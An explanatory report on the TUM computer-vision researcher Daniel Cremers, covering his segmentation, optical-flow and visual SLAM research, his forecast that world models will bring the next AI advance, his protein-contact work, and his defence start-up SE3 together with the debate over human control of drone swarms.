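# Daniel Cremers on the Progress of AI and Europe's Place in It

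## Who Daniel Cremers is and where he has spoken about AI

Daniel Cremers is a German computer scientist and a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where his chair covers computer vision and artificial intelligence (AI). He is also a director of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a joint research centre of Munich's two large universities, TUM and LMU. He specialises in computer vision, the use of computers to extract information such as shape, motion and objects from images. Since 2022 he has also given interviews about AI more broadly, including what kind of system will bring the next advance and how Germany can keep up with foreign competitors.

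### Career

Cremers came to the field from physics. According to the CV on his chair's website, TUM's *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers*, he earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and physics at Heidelberg in 1994 and a master's degree in theoretical physics there in 1997. In 2002 he completed a doctorate in computer science at Mannheim. After two years of postdoctoral work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he worked for a year at Siemens Corporate Research in Princeton, New Jersey. The University of Bonn appointed him associate professor in 2005, when he was 34, and he moved to his present chair in 2009.

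The European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research, has supported him for most of that time. His curriculum vitae lists a Starting Grant in 2009, a Consolidator Grant in 2015, an Advanced Grant in 2020, and Proof of Concept Grants in 2014 and 2018. (The university's official profile, also titled *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers*, dates the Consolidator Grant to 2014 and the Advanced Grant to 2021.) In 2018 he organised the European Conference on Computer Vision in Munich, which drew 3,300 delegates. According to *CREMERS Daniel*, a short biography from the Prairie Institute, an AI institute in Paris, he has more than 500 publications and has founded, advised and invested in start-ups. The companies he co-founded include SE3, which makes software that builds three-dimensional models of places from sensor data and reasons about them.

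### What computer vision tries to do

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness or colour of each point. Nothing in the grid marks where a person ends and the wall behind begins, or how far away either of them is. People work this out without effort, and computer vision tries to make machines do the same. TUM (2016) described possible uses in a feature on Cremers's research: a surgeon could measure a nose while rebuilding it, a tourist could bring home a three-dimensional model of the Sistine Chapel, and a car could react faster to its surroundings.

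When Cremers began, researchers mostly approached such problems by writing a mathematical model of a good answer and having a computer search for it. Over the 2010s, neural networks took over much of this work. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets using examples. Cremers has used both approaches, and two pieces of his research show the difference.

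### Segmentation by minimising an energy

Segmentation means dividing an image into regions, typically an object and its background. Cremers's dissertation, *Statistical Shape Knowledge in Variational Image Segmentation* (2002), illustrates the difficulty with a well-known puzzle picture of a Dalmatian among fallen leaves, in pure black and white. The dog's spots look just like the leaves, so no rule about brightness or texture will separate them. People still find the dog after a while, and more easily once told to look for a Dalmatian. Cremers took this as a sign that human vision combines the image with prior knowledge, and he set out to make a computer do the same.

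His method places a closed curve $C$ on an image $f$ and gives every possible curve a score, which the field calls an energy by analogy with physics:

$$E(C) = E_{\text{image}}(f, C) + \alpha \, E_{\text{knowledge}}(C)$$

The computer chooses the curve with the lowest total. The first term is low when the curve divides the image well, and the second is low when the curve resembles shapes from a training set. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, and when it is zero, the result depends only on the image.

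A later overview, *Image Segmentation with Shape Priors* (Cremers, 2010), gives a simple version of the image term. The computer averages the brightness inside each region, then adds up the squared differences between each pixel and its region's average. Suppose a figure of brightness 20 stands before a wall of brightness 200. A curve that follows the figure exactly leaves two uniform regions and scores zero. If the curve also takes in an equal area of wall, the average inside rises to 110. Every pixel inside then differs from that average by 90 and adds 8,100 to the score.

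The knowledge term comes from example silhouettes, say of hands. The computer describes each outline by the coordinates of a fixed number of control points, and it shifts, turns and scales the outlines until they line up. It then works out the average outline $\bar z$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the examples vary around that average. For a new outline $z$, aligned in the same way, the energy is (up to a constant)

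$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z-\bar z)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\bar z).$$

The method penalizes a departure from the average lightly if many of the training hands share it and heavily if none do. This works for examples that cluster around one typical shape, but less well for a mixture such as left and right hands, so Cremers developed a nonlinear version that can represent several clusters at once.

To find the answer, the computer starts from a rough curve and repeatedly moves it in whichever direction lowers the energy fastest, a procedure called gradient descent. In one of the overview's examples, something covers part of a hand, and the shape term fills in the part of the outline missing from the image.

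The formula also has a probabilistic interpretation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a curve given the image is proportional to $P(f \mid C)\,P(C)$, the probability of the image given the curve times the probability of the curve before anyone has seen the image. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into the sum of the two terms above, so the curve with the lowest energy is also the most probable one.

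Cremers himself named several limits of his method. Somebody has to choose in advance whether the computer should use brightness, motion or another cue. The dissertation handles only one closed curve at a time, and a silhouette is a poor description of something like a face. The method learned only the shape statistics from data. Cremers worked out everything else by hand, including the form of the energy and the way the two terms combine.

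Gradient descent can also settle in a shallow valley of the energy while a deeper one lies elsewhere, so the result may depend on where the curve started. A convex function avoids this problem because it is shaped like a single bowl, and any low point the descent finds is the lowest. Most energies in image processing, however, are not convex. Cremers's work on this difficulty was central to his winning the Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award. The German Research Foundation (DFG) chose him and nine others from 120 nominees for the 2016 prize, and gave each 2.5 million euros for research. DFG's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize 2016* credits him with developing convex optimisation so that it could solve complex non-convex problems. It describes his algorithms as much more effective at reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images, removing noise and recognising similar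 three-dimensional forms.

### FlowNet and the move to learned networks

Optical flow is the apparent motion between two images. For each pixel in the first image, the computer has to find where the same part of the scene appears in the second. Variational methods, which minimise an energy, had dominated this task since 1981, and in 2009 Cremers had co-written one of the papers that improved them.

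Six years later, he and eight colleagues from Freiburg and TUM published *FlowNet* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2015). *FlowNet* instead trained a convolutional network to produce the arrows directly from the two images. Such a network passes an image through successive layers of small learned filters. The first part of the network shrinks the image step by step, so that later layers can relate points that lie far apart. The second part enlarges the result and brings back fine detail from the earlier layers. It stops at a quarter of the original resolution, and plain interpolation then enlarges the output to full size.

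The team built two versions. FlowNetSimple receives the two images stacked together and must learn how to compare them. FlowNetCorr first processes each image separately, then uses a "correlation layer" to multiply the features at each location in the first image with those at nearby locations in the second. A large product suggests a match. This layer uses a matching method designed by people and has nothing that training can adjust, unlike the learned network around it.

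Training needed far more examples than anyone had. The true motion of every pixel is very hard to establish in real scenes, and the largest existing collection, Sintel, had 1,041 image pairs from an animated film. So the team made its own dataset, Flying Chairs. They pasted computer-rendered chairs (809 types, each from 62 angles) onto 964 Flickr photographs of cities, landscapes and mountains, then moved the chairs and backgrounds by random amounts. The resulting 22,872 image pairs look nothing like the real world, but the team knew the true motion of every pixel because they had chosen the movements.

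The main result was that training on the chairs carried over to other scenes. On the harder version of Sintel, which includes blur and fog, FlowNetSimple's arrows missed the true position by 8.43 pixels on average without any training on Sintel. This was better than the established method LDOF (9.12) but worse than EpicFlow (6.29), the best of the older methods. With extra training on Sintel and a final clean-up, the error fell to 7.22, level with DeepFlow, another strong older method. The clean-up was a variational method, so FlowNet's best scores combined the new approach with the old. The network's clearest advantage was speed. Without the clean-up, FlowNetSimple took 0.08 seconds per pair on a graphics processor. EpicFlow took 16 seconds, but on an ordinary processor, so the comparison is rough.

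The built-in matching turned out to be unnecessary. FlowNetCorr did better on the chairs and on the cleaner version of Sintel, but FlowNetSimple did better on the harder version, with an error of 8.43 pixels against 8.81. Fischer and colleagues suspected that FlowNetCorr had adapted too closely to the chairs, and thought this could become an advantage with more realistic training data.

The older methods remained more accurate for about another year. Ilg, Mayer and colleagues (2016), from the Freiburg group, published a follow-up, *FlowNet 2.0*, without Cremers. They conceded that the first FlowNet could not compete with variational methods on real-world data and small motions. They cut the error by more than half and matched the best methods of the time by changing the order of the training data, stacking several networks and adding one for small motions.

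### Where he has spoken about AI

MCML's news page on Cremers lists most of his public appearances. Most dates below come from MCML's notices, which may have appeared some days after the events. Where the language of an appearance is given as probable, it is inferred from the venue.

| Date | Outlet or event | Format | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich daily | Newspaper interview, with Bernd Bischl | German |
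| October 2022 | Industrial AI Podcast | Audio, 58 minutes, with Bernd Bischl and Thomas Seidl | Probably English |
| December 2023 | Deutsches Museum, Munich | Public lecture | Probably German |
| February 2024 | Der Griesbauer, a YouTube channel | Video conversation | Probably German |
| April 2024 | AI Days, Paris | Presentation of MCML | Not stated |
| November 2024 | TUM Talk for Mid-Sized Businesses | Talk | Probably German |
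| December 2024 | TUM News | Interview | Not stated; MCML quotes it in English |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Symposium on generative AI | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Everlast AI, a technology channel | Interview | Probably German |

The two interviews from 2022 dealt mainly with research policy. Cremers and his fellow MCML director Bischl talked to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* about the future of AI research in Munich. Seidl, the third director, joined them for the podcast episode, Industrial AI Podcast's *MCML* (2022), which came out on 26 October. Its podcast.de listing, also titled *MCML*, mentions the competition for the best researchers and includes the question of what is left for universities to do when they compete with Meta, Alphabet and Amazon's cloud division. MCML's *Industrial AI Podcast* (2022) lists the same questions without the answers. Both interviews predate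 the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so they don't show what he thinks of the chatbots that followed.

He discussed more philosophical matters with Josef Griesbauer, a professor at Kempten University of Applied Sciences. MCML's *Daniel Cremers About AI and Machine Learning* (2024) mentions the concept of intelligence, free will and the importance of emotions for AI as topics. The Everlast AI interview is the most recent and focuses most on where the technology is going. MCML's *Daniel Cremers Featured in Everlast AI* (2026) reports his view that the next major breakthrough will be world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, and not ChatGPT. He also discussed self-driving cars and what Germany must do to stay competitive.

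A few other appearances have no clear date. He talked about his path from physics to AI and about cooperation between science and industry in *Episode #7* of OpenCV's podcast for entrepreneurs. A press release on idw, a German science news service, lists him on a panel about the future of AI with Bavaria's science minister, Markus Blume. His curriculum vitae also links to public lectures, including one on self-driving cars and two in German, one about recent developments in computer vision and the other about the past and future of AI.

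This report relies on summaries and listings of all these appearances, not the full articles or recordings; of the works discussed above, only the FlowNet paper was read in full. This limits how much can be concluded from the interviews. MCML, which Cremers helps to direct, writes its notices as publicity, and they tend to name a topic without giving his answer. The Everlast notice, for example, mentions that he analysed the competition between Tesla and Waymo, but not which company he thinks is ahead. Only two of the notices quote him. MCML's *Daniel Cremers at TUM Talk for Mid-Sized Businesses* (2024) quotes his conviction that "everything that exists can be made even better", which he offered as a motive for both scientists and companies. In the TUM interview, according to MCML's *Daniel Cremers on AI's Role in Improving Lives* (2024), he said that "the goal of AI is to make our lives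 easier" and hoped that it would help above all with routine tasks.

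## Language models, world models and the next advance in AI

Cremers made his clearest forecast about AI in the Everlast AI interview of May 2026. According to MCML's summary, he expects the next major breakthrough to come from world models, not from ChatGPT, because the future of AI relies on systems that understand and predict the three-dimensional physical world. MCML calls this crucial for robotics and self-driving cars. The summary doesn't include how soon he expects the breakthrough or whether he thinks a language model could develop into a world model. Cremers has a commercial interest in the forecast, since his start-up SE3 sells spatial AI.

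Cremers was already speaking about the physical world in December 2023, when his lecture at the Deutsches Museum moved from chess computers to reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from flat images, and then to making the dynamic world comprehensible to AI (MCML, 2023). His earlier opinion of language models is harder to establish. MCML's *Daniel Cremers at the AI Days in Paris* (2024) places him on a panel about the future of AI with Yann LeCun, Michael Jordan and others. MCML's *Daniel Cremers at AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that he discussed the mathematical foundations and scaling of generative AI. Both notices give his topics but not his opinions, so they do not show whether the rise of chatbots changed his mind.

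### How a world model works

In a typical design, an encoder $E$ turns an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, into a state $s_t$. The state is a list of numbers that keeps what matters for prediction and drops the rest. A predictor $F$ then takes the state and a possible action $a_t$ and estimates the state that would follow:

$$s_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$$

To choose an action, a planner tries many candidates in the model and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost:

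$$a_t^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \; C\big(F(s_t, a)\big)$$

The cost $C$ measures how far an outcome is from the goal. For longer tasks, the planner looks several steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back into $F$, but small errors then build up.

Suppose a robot has to push a cup 10 centimetres to the right, and the edge of the table is 15 centimetres away. The encoder produces a state that represents where the cup and the edge are. The planner tries four pushes in the model while the arm stays still. Each push gets a penalty equal to the cup's final distance from the target in centimetres, plus 100 if the cup tips or falls.

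| Push | Predicted result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, near the base | Cup slides 4 cm | 6 |
| Medium, near the base | Cup slides 9 cm | 1 |
| Hard, near the base | Cup slides off the table | Over 100 |
| Medium, near the rim | Cup tips over | Over 100 |

The robot makes the medium push near the base. If the table is stickier than the model predicted, the cup may stop after 7 centimetres. The robot then takes a new image and plans another push of 3 centimetres. The gap between the predicted 9 centimetres and the actual 7 is also useful for training. Training adjusts $F$ to shrink such gaps over many recorded pushes, so nobody has to write down the laws of friction.

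Not every system called a world model has all these parts. Google's Genie 3 generates the next video frame after a user presses left, right or forward, as its researchers explained in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* in May 2026. It predicts the result of an action, but the user chooses the action. The researchers mainly want to use it as a simulator, where a robot could practise a task without millions of failed attempts in a real room.

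### How this differs from predicting the next word

A large language model is also a predictor. Given the pieces of text $w_1, \dots, w_t$, it estimates

$$P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t),$$

the probability of each possible next piece. Such a model has no trouble completing a sentence about a cup that someone pushes off a table, because countless texts describe things falling. Very few texts record how far a half-full cup slides on a wooden table after a push of a certain strength, and the robot needs exactly that. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point to Fortune (2026). Picking up a coffee mug, he said, involves the geometry of the world, the movement of the hand and the contact with the cup, and is much more complex than predicting the next word.

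Language models and world models work more alike than this suggests. Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the research on Genie, told heise online that it is "more of a language model than a classic video model". A classic video model generates a whole clip at once, while Genie generates one frame after another, much as a chatbot generates a sentence word by word. Unlike a chatbot, Genie learns from images and takes actions as input.

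Predicting pictures does not guarantee a stable model of the scene, either. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated video in which a dog loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat, which then turns into a sofa. A good world model would keep track of the collar and the love seat while they were out of view.

### Do language models lack physical understanding?

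Cremers bases his forecast on the idea that today's leading models understand the physical world poorly. Questions about pictures can test only part of that understanding, because perception is only the first step. In the cup example, a model can see the cup correctly and still misjudge how far it will slide.

Robots provide a more direct test. According to heise online, robotics teams in May 2026 were still working on what they call the control problem, whether a robot can reliably grasp any object or walk on any surface. In October, TUM (2026) opened a centre, RoboGym, where about 100 humanoid and service robots will initially learn specific skills and processes in 48 training cells. TUM would have less reason to build it if a general model could already run any robot in any kitchen. This evidence is indirect, however, and doesn't separate poor prediction from other obstacles such as clumsy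 hands.

The best argument against Cremers comes from mathematics. In July 2025, ten months before his interview, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language and needed no model of the physical world. If Cremers meant the next big advance of any kind, it could come from improving such models, without a breakthrough in world models.

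Cremers may well have meant the advance that robots and cars need, and a mathematical proof is weak evidence about that. Mathematics consists of symbols, a computer can check every step, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. There is no comparable check for a robot's plan, so a mistake may become clear only after the robot has dropped a cup.

### Does it take a different kind of model?

Even if language models lack physical understanding, they might acquire it from more video and more practice with robots. According to *AI research*, an overview from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, people can imagine a bouncing ball and implicitly understand the physics, but it is still unclear whether language models can form such detailed internal models, or ever will. Björn Ommer, a colleague of Cremers at MCML, is more optimistic about existing systems. He told Lüber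 (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is like electricity*, that calling chatbots mere next-word guessers is too simplistic, like saying that playing the piano just means pressing the right keys at the right time.

Genie makes the question harder to settle because it applies the step-by-step prediction of language models to images. If robots eventually run on a single network trained on text, video and actions together, Cremers could call it a world model, while his critics could call it a bigger language model. Parker-Holder told heise online that companies use the term "world model" for very different systems that are hardly comparable. He said the field was where language models were in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. Genie could not yet produce moving people, ambient sound or 4K resolution. His assessment is consistent with a breakthrough still to come, though his job is to build one.

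If world models succeed as Cremers predicts, they could also make the current methods of his own field, computer vision, less important. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT, quoted by Woods (2026) in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, believes that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". He argues that researchers still tune models for separate tasks such as segmentation and three-dimensional reconstruction, while world models skip these intermediate steps and solve a much more general problem. Cremers has spent much of his career on those two tasks, and SE3 builds explicit three-dimensional models of places. According to MCML's summary, he calls for systems that understand the 3D world, which leaves open whether those systems need an explicit 3D model.

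### Did his team anticipate AlphaFold?

MCML reports that in the same interview Cremers discussed how his team anticipated the ideas behind AlphaFold years before DeepMind. AlphaFold is the Google laboratory's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MCML does not name a paper in its notice, but the likely one is *Protein contact prediction from amino acid co-evolution using convolutional networks*, which Cremers wrote with Golkov, Skwark and others. It appeared at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2016.

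A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. A contact map describes that shape as a grid, $L \times L$ for a chain of $L$ amino acids, that marks which pairs touch. If one of two touching amino acids mutates and spoils the fit, the other comes under evolutionary pressure to change as well. The two positions therefore tend to vary together across related proteins, which is a clue that they touch.

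Plain correlations mislead, however. If A touches both B and C, then B and C may vary together without touching. To separate direct links from indirect ones, researchers fitted a Potts model, which comes from physics and gives a sequence $x$ the probability

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ records which amino acids are common at position $i$, and $J_{ij}$ records which combinations evolution favours at positions $i$ and $j$. With 20 amino acids and a gap symbol, each $J_{ij}$ is a table of $21 \times 21 = 441$ numbers. The standard method, plmDCA, reduced each table to one score.

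Golkov and colleagues kept all 441 numbers. They treated the data as an image with 441 values per pixel, where a colour photograph has three, and used it to train a convolutional network, the type behind FlowNet. The first of its three layers compresses the 441 values to 128, which pushes the network to group amino acids with similar properties. The next two use the surrounding pixels, which help because, for example, two helices that lie against each other leave a checkerboard pattern in the contact map.

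The team trained the network on 231 proteins from the 2010 and 2012 rounds of CASP, a contest in which groups predict structures that are not yet public, and tested it on 89 from 2014. For pairs far apart in the chain, which help most in working out the overall shape, they evaluated the $L$ most confident predictions for each protein. The network got 43% of them right, compared with 34% for MetaPSICOV, the best contact predictor in the 2014 contest, and 29% for plmDCA. The comparison with plmDCA is especially direct because both methods started from the same coupling tables. MetaPSICOV was slightly better on the most confident short-range contacts and on proteins with few known relatives.

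The conference's referees mostly liked the result, but their reviews, collected in NIPS's *Protein contact prediction from amino acid co-evolution using convolutional networks* (2016), also include objections that bear on Cremers's claim. One referee called the machine learning standard and off-the-shelf. Another criticised the use of only 307 examples when more than 100,000 structures were available, and asked for a comparison with PconsC2, a 2014 method that already learned spatial patterns from the output of plmDCA. PconsC2's lead author, Marcin Skwark, was also the second author of the 2016 paper, so at least part of the idea came to the team with him.

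Other groups were taking the same approach. Deep learning was introduced to contact prediction at the 2012 contest, according to *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019). A year later, *Protein Contact Prediction by Integrating Joint Evolutionary Coupling Analysis and Supervised Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2013) combined co-evolution with learning from known structures.

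*Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016), from Chicago, was the closest rival. It also treated the contact map as an image, but used dozens of layers and 6,767 training proteins. On 105 targets from the 2014 contest, the Chicago network got 55% of the same kind of long-range predictions right, against 35% for MetaPSICOV. The Munich network was tested on a different set, but MetaPSICOV scored about the same on both, so the Chicago network was probably well ahead. Wang and colleagues also used their predicted contacts to fold whole proteins, and got 203 of 579 right, against 79 with MetaPSICOV's contacts. Their paper dates from September 2016, three months before the conference in Barcelona, but conference papers go to referees months in advance, so the two groups probably worked independently.

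DeepMind entered the contest in 2018. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the first AlphaFold, which, like the method in the Munich paper, ran a convolutional network over a grid of amino acid pairs, with co-evolution data as input. AlphaFold was far larger than the Munich network, with 220 blocks of layers and, according to the review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, roughly 29,000 training proteins.

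The network also gave a probability for every range of distances between each pair, where earlier systems had mostly predicted contact or no contact. Two groups besides DeepMind also predicted distances for the same contest, according to the review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. Senior and colleagues turned the network's probabilities into an energy by taking negative logarithms, then adjusted the chain's shape by gradient descent until the energy stopped falling. Cremers had used the same two techniques to find outlines in images, but they are textbook methods, so the overlap isn't evidence of influence. AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 protein sections that had no usable template, compared with 14 for the next best entry.

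The version of AlphaFold that made the program famous followed in 2020. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) call it "a completely different model" from the 2018 system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. It starts from the aligned sequences and does not need the coupling tables that the Munich network used. Its layers pass information back and forth between the alignment and a grid of amino acid pairs, and check pairs in groups of three, because three distances must fit together as a triangle. Another module outputs the positions of the atoms directly. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8.

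Cremers's team published one ingredient of the first AlphaFold in 2016, two years before DeepMind introduced that system. The team also kept co-evolution data instead of discarding it, an approach that the second AlphaFold later took much further. But other groups had that ingredient too, and the 2016 paper stopped at contact maps. It did not predict distances, as the 2018 system did, or construct a structure directly, the step that made the 2020 system so accurate.

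## Self-driving cars, military systems and the risks of AI

The risk of AI closest to Cremers's research is that a machine misjudges its surroundings. A car that estimates a pedestrian is 40 metres away when the true distance is 30 may brake too late. Cremers's 2023 lecture at the Deutsches Museum was about computer vision for self-driving cars, and MCML reports that he explained how programs distinguish the drivable parts of a scene from the rest. A car also has to estimate its distance from objects and its own motion.

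### How a moving camera recovers depth

A single photograph does not show how far away an object is, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. When the camera moves, however, near objects shift more between images than distant ones. Jakob Engel, Thomas Schöps and Cremers used this shift in *LSD-SLAM* (2014), a method that works out a camera's path and a three-dimensional map from the video of one ordinary camera. It runs in real time on a standard processor. Most earlier systems matched distinctive points, such as corners, between images and ignored everything else. LSD-SLAM compares the brightness of the images directly, so it can also use edges and other detail.

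The difficulty is circular. To calculate how far away a lamp post is, the computer must know how the camera moved, and to calculate how the camera moved, it must know how far away things are. LSD-SLAM alternates between the two. It keeps a reference image with an estimated depth $d_p$ for each usable pixel $p$. When a new image arrives, it looks for the camera motion $\xi$ that gives the lowest value of

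$$E(\xi) = \sum_{p} \rho\left(\frac{I_{\text{ref}}(p) - I_{\text{new}}\big(\omega(p, d_p, \xi)\big)}{\sigma_p}\right).$$

$I$ is brightness, and $\omega$ gives the position where the pixel should appear in the new image if the camera has moved by $\xi$. The motion consists of six numbers, three for the change of position and three for the rotation. Dividing by $\sigma_p$ gives less weight to pixels whose depth is uncertain, and the function $\rho$ stops a few very bad matches from dominating the sum. The computer then holds the motion fixed and uses the new image to improve the depths. It starts with random depths, which settle during the first seconds of movement.

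Suppose a road sign appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre, the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, and the car drives 1 metre straight ahead. If the sign was 20 metres ahead before the car moved, it is 2 metres to the side and should now appear $1000 \times 2/19 = 105.3$ pixels from the centre. If it was 40 metres ahead, it is 4 metres to the side and should now appear $1000 \times 4/39 = 102.6$ pixels from the centre. The computer checks which of these positions in the new image matches the sign's brightness.

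The estimate is less precise when the sign is farther away. After the car has driven that metre, signs at 40 and 44 metres would appear only a quarter of a pixel apart. After 10 metres the gap is almost 4 pixels, so the estimate improves, but by then the car is much closer to the sign.

LSD-SLAM recovers the shape of a scene but not its size, because a single camera would record the same video if the scene were twice as large and the car drove twice as fast. In the example above, the sign would also appear at 105.3 pixels if it were 40 metres away and the car had driven 2 metres. A car therefore needs something else, such as a wheel sensor or a second camera, to convert the result into metres. A camera that only turns on the spot provides no information about depth.

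Other failures come from assuming that the scene stands still and that each point in it keeps its brightness. Reflections violate the brightness assumption, and so does a sudden change of exposure at the end of a tunnel. On a blank wall many depths fit equally well, which is why LSD-SLAM estimates depth only where the brightness changes sharply. If the camera moves too far between images, the search can settle on the wrong motion. Cremers had the same problem with non-convex energies in segmentation. Traffic is even harder, because a car driving ahead at the same speed hardly shifts in the image, so the system calculates that it is very far away.

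Cremers's group has kept working on these weaknesses. MCML lists a 2025 prize for CoProU-VO, a network that estimates both camera motion and how reliable each part of the image is, which reduces the errors caused by moving objects. Object detection is another approach, since a network that recognises a car can estimate its distance partly from its appearance. According to MCML, Cremers, Malaz Tamim and Johannes Meier received the best paper award in June 2026 at DriveX, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, for work on multi-view 3D object detection. This combines several camera views to estimate the position, size and direction of each object. MCML's notice includes no error rates, and a workshop prize is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on the road.

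### Tesla and Waymo

Cremers compared Tesla and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, in his Everlast AI interview, but MCML does not report his conclusion. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light.

Much of the case for lidar rests on the weaknesses of LSD-SLAM. Lidar measures distance by timing how long light takes to reach an object and return, which is about 267 nanoseconds for an object 40 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres, whether the object is 10 metres away or 100. Lidar also works in the dark and on a blank wall, and it measures a moving car as easily as a parked one. It works poorly in fog and heavy spray and cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so lidar cars carry cameras as well.

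Supporters of cameras answer that people drive by sight and that engineers designed the roads for human drivers. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, which gives Tesla video from millions of vehicles. Besides using the geometry above, a network trained on that video can learn how large a lorry usually is or how a road narrows towards the horizon. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors cause trouble when their readings conflict and the software has to choose between them. But a conflict is also a sign that one of the readings may be wrong. When low sun dazzles a camera, a car without other sensors has nothing to check the image against.

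Road data are needed to measure how rare the remaining errors are. A team at Waymo (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks for the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This figure comes from the company and is old as of late 2026. It also does not isolate the effect of lidar, since Waymo uses detailed maps and serves only selected areas. Tesla's much larger mileage comes mainly from cars whose drivers must supervise, and crashes that those drivers prevent are not counted. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. Comparing the two companies' published rates would therefore be misleading.

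The technology analyst Mario Herger told Dickmann (2026) that Waymo was the most visible and advanced robotaxi service, and named Tesla among many other providers. This is one observer's judgement. Herger also thought the remaining hurdles were mainly scaling, operations and regulation. If he is right, robotaxis in well-mapped cities may not need the breakthrough in world models that Cremers expects, though cars that can drive anywhere still might.

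### SE3

SE3 uses the same geometry mainly for military machines. Its name is the mathematical term for the position and rotation of a rigid object in space, which the six numbers of $\xi$ describe. Cremers met his co-founder Lukas Köstler at a climbing gym, according to TUM's *How autonomous systems learn to understand their environment* (2026). Köstler then became a doctoral student in Cremers's department, where Simon Klenk also worked. Köstler told Lunden (*SE3 Labs unveils its spatial AI tools for defence*, 2026) that he first had the idea for the company while working for Tesla. He is chief executive, Klenk is chief technology officer and Cremers is chief science officer.

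The software's first task is to keep a drone on course when an enemy jams the satellite signal. According to Tech.eu, it combines visual-inertial odometry with map matching. Visual-inertial odometry tracks the camera's motion, much as LSD-SLAM does, and adds measurements from motion sensors. These sensors measure acceleration in real units, which supplies the missing scale. Small errors still add up over a long flight, so the software also compares the camera's images with a map to correct its estimate of the drone's position.

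Each machine builds a three-dimensional model of its surroundings as it moves, and places objects in it with an error of less than a metre. The drones and ground vehicles of a swarm share this model, and people can ask questions about it in ordinary language. TUM gives civilian examples, such as how many solar panels would fit on a district's roofs, and emergency ones, such as which roads are passable. Lunden reports that SE3 adapts existing language models to answer these questions. Köstler wants to build a system that answers questions about a place, or a battlefield, as well as a person with the same data could.

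Lunden describes the product as built around a proprietary piece of hardware, while MCML's *SE3 Labs Co-Founded by Daniel Cremers Featured in Handelsblatt* (2026) describes it as software that does not depend on particular hardware. Customers can also buy individual parts. The drone software company Auterion is integrating SE3's technology, but many drone makers write their own software. Larger German firms such as Helsing also compete in the same market.

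The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, already use the technology in many projects, according to TUM. The company told Lunden that forces in Ukraine and other, unnamed allies use it too. It also says that in recent exercises it cut the "sensor-to-shooter" time, between detecting a target and firing at it, roughly tenfold. Tech.eu repeats this claim without giving the times or describing the exercises, so it is hard to judge.

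By June 2026 SE3 had raised 5.5 million euros from Lakestar, Seedcamp and others. On 12 November it closed a further round of 30 million dollars, according to hartpunkt's *SE3 Labs sammelt 30 Millionen US-Dollar in einer Series-A-Finanzierungsrunde ein* (2026). In *SE3, a German startup building 'spatial intelligence' for military drones*, Kahn (2026) reports that the venture capital firm Accel led the round and describes the company's software for autonomous drones and for commanding swarms across a battlefield. Cremers, the chief science officer of this defence company, is also a director of a public research centre.

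### Human control over armed drones

Cremers's published comments on SE3 are technical. He told TUM that the technology should "truly understand the three-dimensional world", meaning how buildings, streets and terrain relate to one another, and he did not discuss weapons there. According to the company's account, as reported by Tech.eu, one operator commands the whole swarm by voice, the software turns the order into behaviour for each machine, and the machines change their routes without the operator. The account does not state who must approve an attack or whether an operator can cancel one.

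The main objection to autonomous weapons is that software would make judgments that the law of war leaves to people, about whether a target is military and whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2021 that the user of such a weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

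SE3's product may not fall under that definition, because a person could still choose every target. But human approval can become a formality. If 20 drones each need one decision every five minutes, their operator has 15 seconds for each. A shorter sensor-to-shooter time makes this worse if the time is saved by skipping a second look, but not if it is saved by sending coordinates faster. Tech.eu presents it as an advantage that a shared model lets every machine converge on the same target, but if the model has mistaken a civilian van for a military one, every machine will have the wrong target.

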